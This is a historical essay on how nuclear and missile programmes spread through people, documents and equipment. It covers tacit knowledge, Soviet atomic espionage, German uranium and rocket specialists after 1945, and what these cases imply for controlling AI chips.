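# People versus equipment as proliferation channels: the record of weapons programmes and its bearing on AI chip controls

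## What spreads a weapon, and how to tell which part mattered

Proliferation is the spread of a weapon, or of the ability to make it, to states or groups that lacked it. Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union followed in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964 and India in 1974, and Israel, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea also built weapons. Each later country drew on some mix of foreign training, published science, espionage, purchased machinery and help from allies, and the order of events alone rarely shows which of these mattered.

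Governments need to know which part mattered because they can restrict goods, documents or people, and each kind of restriction has drawbacks. Export controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. They cover many dual-use goods, which have civilian as well as military uses, so they also burden ordinary manufacturers. Secrecy keeps documents from friends as well as rivals. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from American nuclear information, although British scientists had helped to build the bomb. Limits on who may study or work in a laboratory turn away students with no interest in weapons.

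The same choice now arises for artificial intelligence. Compute-centric nonproliferation is the attempt to slow the spread of advanced AI mainly by controlling chips, the machines that make them, and access to data centres. It focuses much more on equipment than on researchers and publications.

### Five things that travel

People carry skills between countries as spies, recruited or deported engineers, foreign advisers and students who come home. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) finds that returning students mattered most in the nuclear cases. It reports that successful programmes relied on their own nationals, often trained abroad, and almost never recruited foreigners for anything significant. The first programme was an exception, since Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory in New Mexico that designed the American bomb, relied on refugees from Europe and on a British mission.

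Documents are reports, drawings and computer code, which anyone who obtains them can copy. The equipment channel is mostly machines and components, but it also includes materials, above all fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear weapon needs. Some cases are hard to classify. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, could count under people, but Moscow received documents from him.

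Finally, weapons spread through the knowledge that they can be built, which nobody can take back after a public explosion. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) treats this knowledge as important, and *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reprints the argument with the supporting history. Many in France thought only a superpower could build an atomic bomb until the British test of 1952; two years later the French government committed to building one. The hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off a larger one, shows a similar pattern. The United States, unsure for years whether early designs could work, took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen explosion. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three, though France took eight. One explanation is that later countries knew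 the goal was reachable. MacKenzie and Spinardi offer another, that this step may depend less on hands-on skill. The dates cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Knowledge that documents leave out

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in mid-century Britain, who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell." Polanyi had a political purpose, according to Dennis's *The Less Apparent Component* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He feared state planning of science and argued that such personal skill could never belong to a government. Proliferation researchers have used the idea to ask nearly the opposite question, how a government that lacks a skill can acquire it.

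MacKenzie and Spinardi define explicit knowledge as information or instructions that someone can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and send by impersonal means such as a document or a computer file. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put fully into that form, and perhaps nobody can. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle, which most riders could not explain in writing and children learn by trying. The distinction matters for proliferation because explicit knowledge is easier to transfer. Copying a blueprint takes far less effort than drawing it did, but a skill that does not pass from one person to another has to be learned afresh, which may take as long as it did the first time.

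To find out whether weapons design depends on tacit skill, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a newcomer with a good physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One had tried to write a classified textbook of the craft and found that he could not. The designers had a motive to stress practice, since the claim that only practice keeps judgment alive supported the case against a ban on nuclear testing. But the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit skill, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that a world without practising designers would, in a qualified sense, have uninvented the bomb. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility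 and Nuclear Disarmament*, still counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the steps that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

The cyclotron is a clearer case because nobody was keeping it secret. A cyclotron drives charged particles round in a magnetic field until they are fast enough to break into atomic nuclei. Ernest Lawrence and his students at Berkeley had a small one working by early 1931, and they published freely. The principle is simple, but the early machines were hard to run. The staff sealed the vacuum chamber with wax, which cracked, and guided the beam outward by making small trial adjustments to the magnet. The historians J. L. Heilbron and Robert Seidel, quoted in Berkeley Lab's *The First Successful Cyclotron* (2001), estimated that a week at a Berkeley machine was worth six months with its blueprints.

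Prospective builders seem to have agreed. When Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists in the United States, wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate. Berkeley Lab's own history, *The Headmaster and His School*, traces direct ties to Berkeley at almost every cyclotron laboratory of 1939. According to the same history, Japanese physicists reproduced every detail they had seen at Berkeley, including makeshift repairs. These ties alone do not prove that the training was necessary, since anyone who wanted a cyclotron had good reason to visit the place that made them. Frédéric Joliot's experience in Paris is stronger evidence. He had shared a Nobel prize for his work in nuclear physics, but when he tried to build a cyclotron without Berkeley, he got the magnet design wrong and had to ask for help.

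Tacit skill of this sort can eventually be built into equipment. Dennis relates that the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a laboratory method that makes many copies of a stretch of DNA, at first depended on one technician in each laboratory with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers then built the procedure into a standard machine, and a laboratory today needs only someone trained on that machine. Part of what once spread through people now spreads through equipment. Particle accelerators went the same way, and industrial firms can now buy them. Whether a technology spreads through people or through equipment can therefore change over time, depending on whether enough customers want the process for someone to build it into a product.

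Even a recipient of packaged equipment needs absorptive capacity, the ability to put foreign knowledge or equipment to use, which depends on its industry, trained staff and organisation. The builders of the first bomb had no experience of bombs, but they had metallurgists, explosives experts and experimental physicists, many of whom had taught themselves electronics as boys by building amateur radios, according to Dennis. South Africa acquired this capacity deliberately. It had scientists who understood the theory, and in the 1950s and 1960s it sent people to American and European laboratories for training, mostly in peaceful technology. Carrigan notes that five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. By contrast, Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the weapons plant it tried to buy from the Pakistani supplier A. Q. Khan.

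### A laboratory with all the documents

In September 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down, including diagrams, data and test results. They could also use the national stock of fissile material, which no foreign programme could do. Few of them had designed a nuclear weapon. The core was a group of about forty people from Berkeley, half of them physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, and relations with Los Alamos were so bad that face-to-face help was hard to get.

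Livermore's first two tests, on 31 March and 11 April 1953, were both fizzles, explosions far weaker than intended. After the first, more than half of the steel tower holding the device was still standing, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Pushing the Frontiers of Nuclear Weapon Design*. The laboratory's first hydrogen bomb test, in April 1954, gave less than a tenth of the expected yield. The laboratory had its first success in March 1955.

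Dennis takes this as proof of how hard it is to make a weapon without tacit knowledge, even for able people with every document, but the evidence is a little weaker than that because Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. It wanted to be a laboratory of new ideas and tried novel materials and methods, which explains part of the failure. Foreign programmes, which mostly began with more conservative designs, seem to have succeeded at their first tests, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that this counts against a strong version of their thesis. Livermore's failure shows only that complete documents and ready material did not give a new team the judgment to tell which departures from a proven design would work.

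The foreign successes don't show that skill was unimportant. Making fissile material was so slow and expensive that no government had reason to skimp on design, and the designers could practise while the reactors and enrichment plants were being built. Design and production overlap in every national programme, so nobody can say how long the design work alone would have taken.

### The limiting input

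It is more useful to ask what a weapons programme was waiting for than what it got from abroad. The limiting input is the one that arrives last and so sets the earliest date of success. Suppose a country needs a design and a stock of fissile material, starts on both at once, and can test a bomb as soon as it has both. The time to the earliest possible test is then the time taken by whichever is slower, not the sum of the two. All the numbers in the table are invented.

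| Invented case | Design ready | Material ready | Earliest bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| No foreign help | 3 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Stolen designs | 1 year | 5 years | 5 years |
| Stolen designs, plus stolen papers on making the material | 1 year | 4 years | 4 years |
| Foreign equipment for making the material | 3 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| Foreign equipment and stolen designs | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |

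In the second row, stolen designs save the designers two years, but the bomb is finished no sooner. The theft speeds up the bomb only if it also shortens the route to the material, or if something else has already shortened it. Once foreign equipment has cut the wait for material to two years, the three-year design becomes the limiting input. The same theft then saves a full year, after which material is limiting again. So the time a theft saves depends on which input is limiting. Similarly, a control on goods delays a programme only if the goods lie on the slowest path, or if their absence makes that path the slowest. Compute-centric nonproliferation therefore assumes that computing hardware is, and will remain, the limiting input for advanced AI.

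Real programmes are more complicated than the table. Different parts of a programme often compete for the same skilled people, so a stolen design can still bring the date forward by freeing engineers to work on a reactor. Politics may also delay the start, as with the French decision of 1954. And the length of a programme reflects how urgently a government wanted the weapon and how much it would spend, as well as how hard the task was.

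The British and Soviet bomb programmes differed in too many ways for a comparison of their speed to show that people are worth less than documents. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and when Britain began its own bomb in 1947, they compiled a manual from memory, intending to copy the American plutonium bomb. The copy took five years, a year longer than the Soviet Union needed with stolen papers. But the veterans had not worked on every part of the bomb and knew little about handling plutonium metal. Other parts of the British state were also slow to release skilled staff, and Britain had fewer resources to put into making fissile material.

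The best evidence therefore comes from cases where one channel was open and the other shut, with little else changing. These are rare, because a supplier who sends machines usually sends instructors too. One of the clearest is a civilian case, the 156 Projects, a group of large industrial plants in China that the Soviet Union supported in the 1950s with modern machinery and with training for Chinese engineers and technicians. Delays at particular sites, and then the unexpected end of the alliance, left some plants with the machines but not the training. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows steel plants from this programme for over four decades. Plants that received both machines and know-how gained a large and lasting advantage, as the 2022 version of the study reports, while the gains from machines alone were short-lived. Accidents of timing,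 more than merit, decided which plants got what, so the difference is unlikely to reflect better plants having received more help. Steel plants are an imperfect guide to weapons programmes, because a government that wants one bomb may not care whether a plant is still efficient twenty years later.

Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper" for a determined state. A programme without that knowledge fails more often in its early stages, spends more on trial and error, and takes longer, which gives other governments time for diplomacy or economic pressure. He thinks a state with the money, a civilian nuclear industry and the will to put the weapon first will be hard to stop, and he cites North Korea. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), a newspaper summary of their argument, Mackenzie and Spinardi caution that nothing they found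 rules out a crude device made fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts.

Dennis does not estimate the delay, and there is probably no single figure, because it depends on which skill is missing. A team that cannot yet run its enrichment plant loses time every month. But if a team lacks a designer's judgment and the fissile material is still years away, it can learn while it waits.

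## Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, 1941–1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States dropped two on Japan. Spies had given the Soviet Union a working design in 1945, but it then spent nearly four years making the plutonium for it. American forecasts after the war had ranged from two years to never, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and the test came as a shock. Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying five months after the test, and many Americans concluded that stolen secrets had given the Soviet Union the bomb.

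### What the spies passed

Moscow received evidence that a bomb was possible, information about producing fissile material, and the design of the bomb itself.

| Spy | Where he worked | What he passed, or could have passed | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | British civil service | The MAUD report of 1941, a British study of whether a bomb was possible | Feasibility |
| Klaus Fuchs | British project, then New York and Los Alamos | Theory of a uranium enrichment plant; a detailed account of the plutonium bomb; early ideas for a hydrogen bomb | Production and design |
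| Theodore Hall | Los Alamos | The plutonium bomb; methods of enriching uranium | Design and production |
| David Greenglass | Los Alamos workshop | Details of the bomb's explosive parts | Design |
| Oscar Seborer | Oak Ridge, then Los Alamos | No record survives in the West; he worked on firing circuits | Probably design |
| George Koval | Oak Ridge and Dayton, Ohio | Work at plants that made materials for the bomb | Production |
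| Alan Nunn May | Nuclear research in Canada | General information and a small sample of enriched uranium | Production |

Donald Maclean, a British diplomat, added reports on atomic policy. In *Oscar Seborer*, the Los Alamos historian Carr (2020) judges Fuchs the most valuable of the spies. Fuchs was a senior theorist who could attend meetings across the laboratory. He had earlier worked on the theory of the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, so he knew both how to design a bomb and how to make material for it. Hall, who was nineteen when he offered his services, gave Moscow a second account of the same bomb. The two accounts matched, which reassured officials who suspected a hoax.

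Historians are still identifying Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identified Seborer, an army technician, as a fourth Soviet spy at Los Alamos. The New York Times then suggested that he had probably known more than the other three. Carr disagrees, arguing that Seborer's job let him see the circuit that set off the detonators but that he would have known nothing about making plutonium or enriching uranium. Carr infers this from what such a technician was allowed to see, since no document shows what Seborer handed over. Koval's role became public only in 2007, when Russia gave him a posthumous award. Another supposed agent, Perseus, appears in many accounts from the 1990s, but Carr reports a growing consensus that he never existed.

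These spies sent documents, and none of them taught Soviet engineers in person. Koval and Seborer eventually moved to the Soviet Union, but distrust seems to have kept both out of important work.

### Proof that a bomb was possible

The MAUD report, by a committee of British physicists, concluded that a uranium bomb was possible and might be ready within about three years. It reached Moscow in October 1941, while the German army was advancing on the city, and nobody acted on it, according to the historian David Holloway in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police and intelligence, thought the material from his British agents was too good and might be a trap. He once told an intelligence adviser, "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar," according to The Independent's review of Holloway's book *Stalin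 and the Bomb*.

Stalin approved a small project in September 1942, after news of German work had arrived by another route. Igor Kurchatov, a nuclear physicist from Leningrad, led it. When he read the MAUD report late that year, he judged a bomb much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought, but he doubted the country could build one in time for the war. In May 1945, two months before the first American test, he and Beria asked for 400 more people for his laboratory, including support staff. Holloway thinks the whole project then employed about a thousand people, perhaps fewer.

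On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people. The leadership had received secret reports for nearly four years before Hiroshima but had funded only a laboratory, and it began funding an industry after the bomb was used. This sequence is evidence against the view of some historians that espionage persuaded the leadership.

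The reports were more useful to the scientists, who could apply them. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) describes a strong pre-war school of nuclear physics, with the first cyclotron in Europe and regular conferences that foreign physicists attended. Several of its leaders had worked at Cambridge under Ernest Rutherford, including Yuli Khariton, later the chief designer of the bomb, and Pyotr Kapitsa. In 1941 Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich independently calculated that a bomb would need only a small quantity of enriched uranium, but the German invasion stopped them from publishing. Holloway concludes that these people could have built a bomb without intelligence, only "more slowly".

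### Why the first bomb was a copy

Drawings of the American plutonium bomb reached Khariton in the summer of 1945. In *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, an interview from the early 1990s, he told Higgins that he and his colleagues were already working on their own design and argued over whether to drop it. Kapitsa wrote to Stalin that imitating the Americans meant following a long and expensive route. Khariton backed the copy because relations with the United States were getting worse, the government wanted a bomb quickly, and the American one had already worked. The designers also expected severe punishment if their first test failed.

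Copying the bomb still took a great deal of work. Khariton had sketches but not all the calculations behind them, and his team redid the calculations in case the papers were disinformation. Few of the people doing this knew why, because Kurchatov could not reveal his sources. Many scientists believed that another secret Soviet group had worked on the same problems, and they attributed his good guesses to intuition. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, thinks this repetition makes it very hard to say how much time the spying saved.

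The Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design in September 1951. It was smaller than the American one and about twice as powerful. The drawings might therefore have saved the designers about two years, but 1951 is a poor guide to when they would have finished without them, because they had set their own design aside to make the copy and later used what they learned from it. Plutonium was also short, and Khariton suggested that Moscow had no bombs at all between the 1949 and 1951 tests.

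### What the papers did not contain

Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the Soviet Union tried every route to fissile material at once, as the United States had done. It got no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so the first bomb had to use plutonium, which is made in a reactor and then separated chemically from the used fuel. Moscow had some information about these processes from its agents and from the Smyth Report, an official American history published days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The report served as a general guide for engineers new to the subject, but Dennis points out that it contained little about the plutonium bomb.

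Vladimir Barkovsky, who handled scientific intelligence in London during the war, said at a 1996 reunion of the Soviet programme that Moscow had contacts at the American production sites but found it virtually impossible to steal the practical details of fuel reprocessing, metalworking and weapon fabrication. Reed and Kramish, who attended the reunion, report his remarks in *Trinity at Dubna* (1996). Barkovsky had every reason to boast about his service, so this admission carries some weight.

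Liya Sokhina, a chemist who joined the plutonium works in the Urals in 1948, described the consequences at the same meeting. The process a Soviet institute had devised for separating plutonium purified the metal more than a thousand times less well in the plant than its inventors had predicted. The staff redeveloped the whole system with university laboratory equipment and no shielding. Explosions scattered plutonium dust through the building, and Sokhina swept it off the rafters without a mask or gloves. Only about 40 per cent of the metal survived fabrication. Many of her colleagues died in the 1950s.

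### Uranium from Germany

The Soviet programme first needed uranium. The Manhattan Project had ore from the Belgian Congo, but in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its own supply would come from. Reed and Kramish put the Soviet stock at about five tonnes. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to keep the Soviet Union short of uranium. His forces removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was due to pass to Soviet control, and he had the German uranium metal plant near Berlin bombed. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. Many Americans took the shortage to mean that a Soviet bomb was decades away.

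Soviet teams searching eastern Germany in 1945 found a hidden stock of uranium that Groves's men had missed. Holloway gives it as 100 tons of oxide, Reed and Kramish as 45 tonnes of uranium. Both accounts say it saved about a year in starting the first Soviet reactor, but they probably rely on a single remark, since Khariton, who found the stock with another physicist, told Holloway that the estimate was Kurchatov's. In 1946 the Soviet Union located much larger deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains on the border between Czechoslovakia and the Soviet zone of Germany. Most of the early supply came from Eastern Europe, where some 200,000 people were mining uranium by 1951. Within the Soviet Union, more than 250 survey teams found 50 deposits. Uranium proved common enough for a government willing to search for it whatever the cost, and the Soviet stock grew from 5 tonnes in 1945 to 6,800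 in 1955.

German specialists helped the Soviet Union turn uranium ore into the very pure metal that its reactors needed. Nikolaus Riehl had led the group that made uranium metal for the German wartime project. He left for the Soviet Union in mid-1945 with six colleagues, according to the CIA history *On Soviet Nuclear Scent*, and set up production at Elektrostal, a steel town east of Moscow. A later CIA assessment estimated that the Germans there had probably brought forward uranium metal production by 6 to 12 months in 1946. The Soviet government made Riehl a Hero of Socialist Labour after the 1949 nuclear test.

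Holloway puts the number of Germans in the programme at about 200. Many of them worked on enrichment, including the engineers who developed the gas centrifuge in captivity, and that work contributed nothing to the plutonium bomb of 1949. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) explains that people have long disputed how much the Germans mattered, partly because Americans in the 1950s liked to think that Russians could do little without them. Oleynikov, who worked at a Russian weapons laboratory, concluded that the Soviet Union did not need German help to build a bomb but that the help "certainly accelerated" the work. The Moscow Times (2019) repeated his judgment when Russia's state nuclear company released secret papers on the subject.

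American officials also tried to cut off equipment. Henry Lowenhaupt, an intelligence analyst who followed the Soviet programme, recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that the United States put vacuum pumps under export control in April 1946 and blocked a Soviet order. American commanders in Germany later stopped shipments of pumps and special steel to the Soviet zone, where a chemical plant was making supplies for Elektrostal. Lowenhaupt could not tell whether this slowed the bomb, and was sure only that it pushed Soviet industry to make a wider range of goods for itself.

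### What the programme was waiting for

Kurchatov first aimed to test a bomb in 1947, but the dates that Reed and Kramish collected show that a lack of plutonium delayed him. The first Soviet reactor, an experimental one in Moscow, started on 25 December 1946. The production reactor in the Urals started on 10 June 1948. The chemical plant received its first used fuel that December, and by the end of June 1949 it had produced enough plutonium for a bomb. Assembly tests began on 18 August, and the bomb exploded on 29 August. The test came four years after the design arrived but only about two months after there was enough plutonium. Holloway recalled that problems had closed the production reactor for a year, but a stoppage that long hardly fits between June 1948 and June 1949.

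Holloway came to think that uranium supply most distinguished the Soviet project from the American one. The case that it determined the project's speed is strongest for 1945 and 1946, when the experimental reactor could not start without the German stock. The production reactor took 150 tonnes of uranium. In June 1947 Lowenhaupt's office estimated that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide, well above that amount, but had made too little metal to run anything bigger than a pilot reactor. Lowenhaupt later decided that the estimates of available uranium had been too low. If they were even roughly right, the shortage had moved from ore to pure metal by mid-1947. Once the production reactor was running, the slow steps were making, separating and working the plutonium.

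On this reading, Riehl's group of seven saved time when the programme was short of it. Because they knew how to make a material the programme needed, they may have brought the test forward as much as some of the spies did.

The same office calculated in 1947 that the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before January 1950. The analysts assumed that it had just reached the pilot-reactor stage and would then move as fast as the Americans, who had taken 31 months from their first reactor to their first test. The Soviet programme took 32 months, but the analysts' earliest date was still about four months too late because the Moscow reactor had been running since December 1946.

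The best argument that espionage mattered more than these dates suggest is that it warned Soviet physicists of a dead end. Plutonium from a reactor does not work in the simplest kind of bomb. Los Alamos discovered this in 1944 from its first reactor-made samples and had to shift most of its effort to a much harder design, which it tested a year later. Fuchs's warning of the problem was entirely new to Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium to measure. Without it, they might have discovered the problem only after their own reactors were running, and had to start on the harder design while plutonium piled up. The design, rather than the supply of plutonium, would then have held up the bomb. The length of the delay would have depended on how early they noticed the problem, and some of them had been thinking about other designs anyway.

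Spies may also have influenced the Soviet choice between plutonium and enriched uranium. Intelligence on the properties of plutonium arrived in the first half of 1943, and plutonium soon became the preferred material. If the Soviet Union had relied on enriched uranium, its first bomb could hardly have come before 1951. But since it pursued every route to bomb material after Hiroshima, it would probably have built reactors to produce plutonium even without the intelligence.

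### Estimates of the time saved

| Who made the estimate | What saved time | How much | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, 1950 | Fuchs's spying | One to two years on the bomb | Opinion in a magazine interview |
| Federation of American Scientists, 1994 | Western spies together | About two years on the bomb | "Some estimates", which it did not name |
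| Yuli Khariton, early 1990s | Stolen American plans | Two or three years on the bomb | Memory of the work |
| Igor Kurchatov, as Khariton recalled | German uranium stock | One year on the first reactor | Memory of the work |
| CIA | German specialists at Elektrostal | 6 to 12 months on uranium metal | Intelligence assessment |

The Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950) reported Dean's figure from Washington. Dean knew the American programme thoroughly but knew almost nothing about the Soviet one. He was also speaking only of Fuchs, and did not know the full list of other spies. The Federation of American Scientists repeated a number already in circulation, so its statement adds little evidence.

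Khariton is the best witness. He was annoyed at the time with former KGB officers who claimed credit for the bomb, and he and Smirnov wrote against them in *The Khariton version* (1993). He therefore had reason to play down the spies' contribution, yet he gave the highest figure of anyone. His figure is still an old man's recollection of a path he did not take. Holloway, who has studied the Soviet archives for longer than most, offered no number in his 2018 interview. Zhang (2023), in *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples*, ranks intelligence as equal in importance to the domestic effort, and agrees that the Soviet Union could have built the bomb alone with more time and resources.

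The savings in this table cannot be added together, because several overlap and a year gained on the first reactor is a year gained on the bomb only if nothing else held up the production reactor. A reasonable estimate is that the spies saved one to two years, mainly by keeping the design from becoming the limiting input. That estimate would fall towards zero if Soviet physicists would have found the plutonium problem quickly on their own.

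### The hydrogen bomb secret

In 1948 Fuchs also gave Moscow the American ideas for a hydrogen bomb as they had stood at a Los Alamos conference in 1946, and these were worse than useless. The Soviet leadership set up two groups to study such a weapon and showed the intelligence only to the one under Zeldovich. Andrei Sakharov, who was in the other group under Igor Tamm, came up with a different design, with no sign of help from the spies. The first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, used that design.

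The American ideas for a hydrogen bomb that Fuchs passed on were wrong. For *The H-Bomb* (1990; republished by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 2025), Hirsch and Mathews obtained a secret 1952 history by Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos. Bethe wrote that calculations in 1950 had overturned every important point of the 1946 plan, and that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information must have failed in the same way. Khariton told Higgins the same. An untested stolen design can lead the thief into the same dead end as its inventors, but the plutonium bomb was worth copying because it had already been tested successfully.

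Hirsch and Mathews suspected a different leak, the fallout from the successful American hydrogen bomb, first tested in November 1952. A good laboratory might have deduced from the fallout how the bomb worked, and Bethe agreed that Soviet scientists could have done so. Holloway argues from newer documents that they did not. In a 1953 memorandum to the Soviet leadership, officials were unsure whether the American test had been a hydrogen bomb at all. In November 1955, just before the Soviet Union tested its own version of the successful design, its leading scientists wrote that they did not know whether the Americans had thought of it, but guessed so from the size of their explosions. They would have had little reason to write this privately to their own government if they had taken the idea from American fallout, so they had probably learned from the explosions only that something very powerful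 was possible.

### Britain had the people

Britain had Fuchs, the Soviet Union's best source, as well as its other Los Alamos veterans. Dennis notes that Moscow knew Fuchs through his documents, while Britain had him in person, working at the Harwell atomic research centre after his return. The British still had to rebuild much of the process themselves, because American information was closed to them after 1946. They also worried that the American type of bomb might arm itself by accident, and built a slightly different one.

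| | First reactor | Production reactor | First test | First reactor to first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | December 1942 | September 1944 | July 1945 | 31 months |
| Soviet Union | December 1946 | June 1948 | August 1949 | 32 months |
| Britain | August 1947 | October 1950 | October 1952 | 62 months |

Britain tested its first bomb 37 months after the Soviet Union. Its production reactor had started 28 months after the Soviet one, so most of the delay arose while Britain was still building the plant to make plutonium. The bomb-design experience that British scientists had gained at Los Alamos could do little to shorten that delay. It might have saved more time in a country that already had plutonium.

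The gap also reflects how much each government was willing to spend. Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense, and 45,000 workers and thousands of prisoners dug and built the site of the first production reactor, while the British government did not put the bomb ahead of everything else. Soviet agents also kept sending Moscow information after the war. Britain might have been slower still without its Manhattan Project veterans, and the Soviet Union, with that much labour, might have beaten Britain to the bomb without stolen papers.

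## German rocket engineers in foreign service after 1945

At the end of the Second World War, Germany was years ahead of every other country in large rockets. Its V-2, which the engineers called the A-4, was the first long-range ballistic missile. The engine burned only at the start of the flight, and the missile then coasted and fell towards its target. A team under Wernher von Braun developed it at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast and first flew it successfully in October 1942. Germany built about 6,000, mostly in tunnels near Nordhausen, where thousands of concentration camp prisoners died.

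The victors divided the engineers, the missiles and the papers. Over the next twenty years, engineers from the same German programme worked for the United States, the Soviet Union, France and Egypt, with very different results. Since they began with similar training, much of the difference must come from what each host already had and how it used the engineers. The comparison is imperfect because most of the best engineers went to the United States.

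### What each side captured

According to *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi 2000), a history of the Soviet space programme, von Braun's group began planning in January 1945 to move to an area that American troops were likely to reach. By early May the US Army held about 525 of its members. American troops had also found the Nordhausen factory, and they shipped out parts for about 100 missiles before handing the area to the Red Army. The Americans also obtained 14 tons of technical documents that von Braun's team had hidden in a tunnel in the Harz mountains, according to *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)* (Harrison 2000).

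| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Leading engineers | Von Braun and most of his senior colleagues | Helmut Gröttrup |
| Other specialists | Several hundred from the same team | About 200 near Nordhausen in 1945; 1,200 across the Soviet zone by spring 1946 |
| Missiles | Parts for about 100 | Ten complete missiles and some loose parts |
| Documents | 14 tons | Partial sets from Prague and Vienna |
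| Plant | None, since the main sites lay in the Soviet zone | A stripped factory, and engine test stands with more than 50 finished combustion chambers |

Gröttrup had been assistant to the head of the guidance and control laboratory at Peenemünde. Soviet recruiters crossed into the American zone to offer engineers good pay, food and the chance to stay in Germany, which the Americans would not promise. Gröttrup was one of the few who accepted. Boris Chertok, the Soviet guidance engineer who ran the recruiting, thought that Gröttrup and his wife Irmgard mainly wanted to stay in Germany. Historians quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* suggest that left-wing views and a reluctance to play a minor part under von Braun were also motives.

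The Soviet engineers who came to Germany were experienced. Soviet designers had flown a liquid-fuelled rocket in 1933 and led the world in small solid-fuelled ones, such as the Katyusha artillery rocket. But Stalin's purges had wrecked their main institute. Sergei Korolev, later the chief designer of Soviet long-range missiles, and Valentin Glushko, the leading engine specialist, were prisoners from 1938 to 1944. At the end of the war, the V-2's engine was more than fifteen times as powerful as the best Soviet one in use.

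### Learning in Germany

Soviet engineers first saw pieces of a V-2 in August 1944, when the Red Army reached a German test range in Poland. Within about two months they had worked out the missile's layout and calculated its trajectories, and they recommended that the Soviet Union copy it. Aleksei Shakhurin, who ran the aviation industry, consulted the leading aircraft designers. None of them expected rockets to be useful weapons soon, and in November he disbanded the engineers' group.

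Rocket work restarted in Germany, largely at the engineers' own urging and with help from artillery officers who favoured rockets. According to Zak's *German Legacy in the Soviet Rocketry*, 284 Soviet specialists worked there during 1945 and 1946. In July 1945 they set up the Rabe institute at Bleicherode, with a Soviet and a German head. The larger Institute Nordhausen took over in 1946, with Korolev as chief engineer. The institutes' main task was to rebuild a full set of drawings and restart small-scale production.

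The Germans were most useful where the Americans had left gaps. The Soviet engineer Vasily Mishin tracked down a trainload of V-2 papers near Prague, and another team found documents on the guidance system in Vienna. Gröttrup's staff filled in what was still missing. They also traded food, tobacco and alcohol for components from firms in the western zones. Joachim Umpfenbach, a German, directed the firings at the engine test stands until Glushko's own people had learned the procedure and Glushko took over.

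Stalin made apprenticeship to German rocket engineers official policy on 13 May 1946. His decree put Dmitry Ustinov, the minister of armaments, in charge of rocketry, made copying the V-2 a priority, and ordered Soviet specialists to work beside each German to acquire his skills. Soviet specialists had gone to Germany to learn the technology from the people who understood it, and most of them stayed in the field. Siddiqi notes that almost every major chief designer of the Soviet space programme until the late 1980s had served in the Soviet commission in Germany.

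### Deportation and isolation

The same decree required ministries to prepare to move the Germans to the Soviet Union by the end of the year, and to have housing ready by 15 October. Officials hid this from the Germans. On the evening of 21 October, Gröttrup and his senior staff attended a meeting about improving the V-2, and then a party. At about four the next morning, soldiers began waking families across the Soviet zone and telling them to pack.

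The operation, codenamed Osoaviakhim, put close to 7,000 people on 92 trains, according to the foreword to *Gorodomlya Island*, the memoir of Albring, an aerodynamicist who was among them. Mick, in *Serving Two Dictators*, counts some 2,300 experts, not counting their families. Most came from the aircraft industry and other fields, and the list of rocket specialists had only 152 names.

Some of the German engineers went to NII-88, the new missile institute outside Moscow, and others to its branch on Gorodomlya, an island in Lake Seliger about 240 kilometres to the northwest. By June 1948 nearly all were on the island. Ustinov at first flattered Gröttrup, telling him, "You're to give the orders! You are C-in-C of rocket construction!" The Soviet authorities paid the Germans well, sometimes more than their Soviet counterparts, but kept them behind barbed wire and told them nothing about Korolev's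 work.

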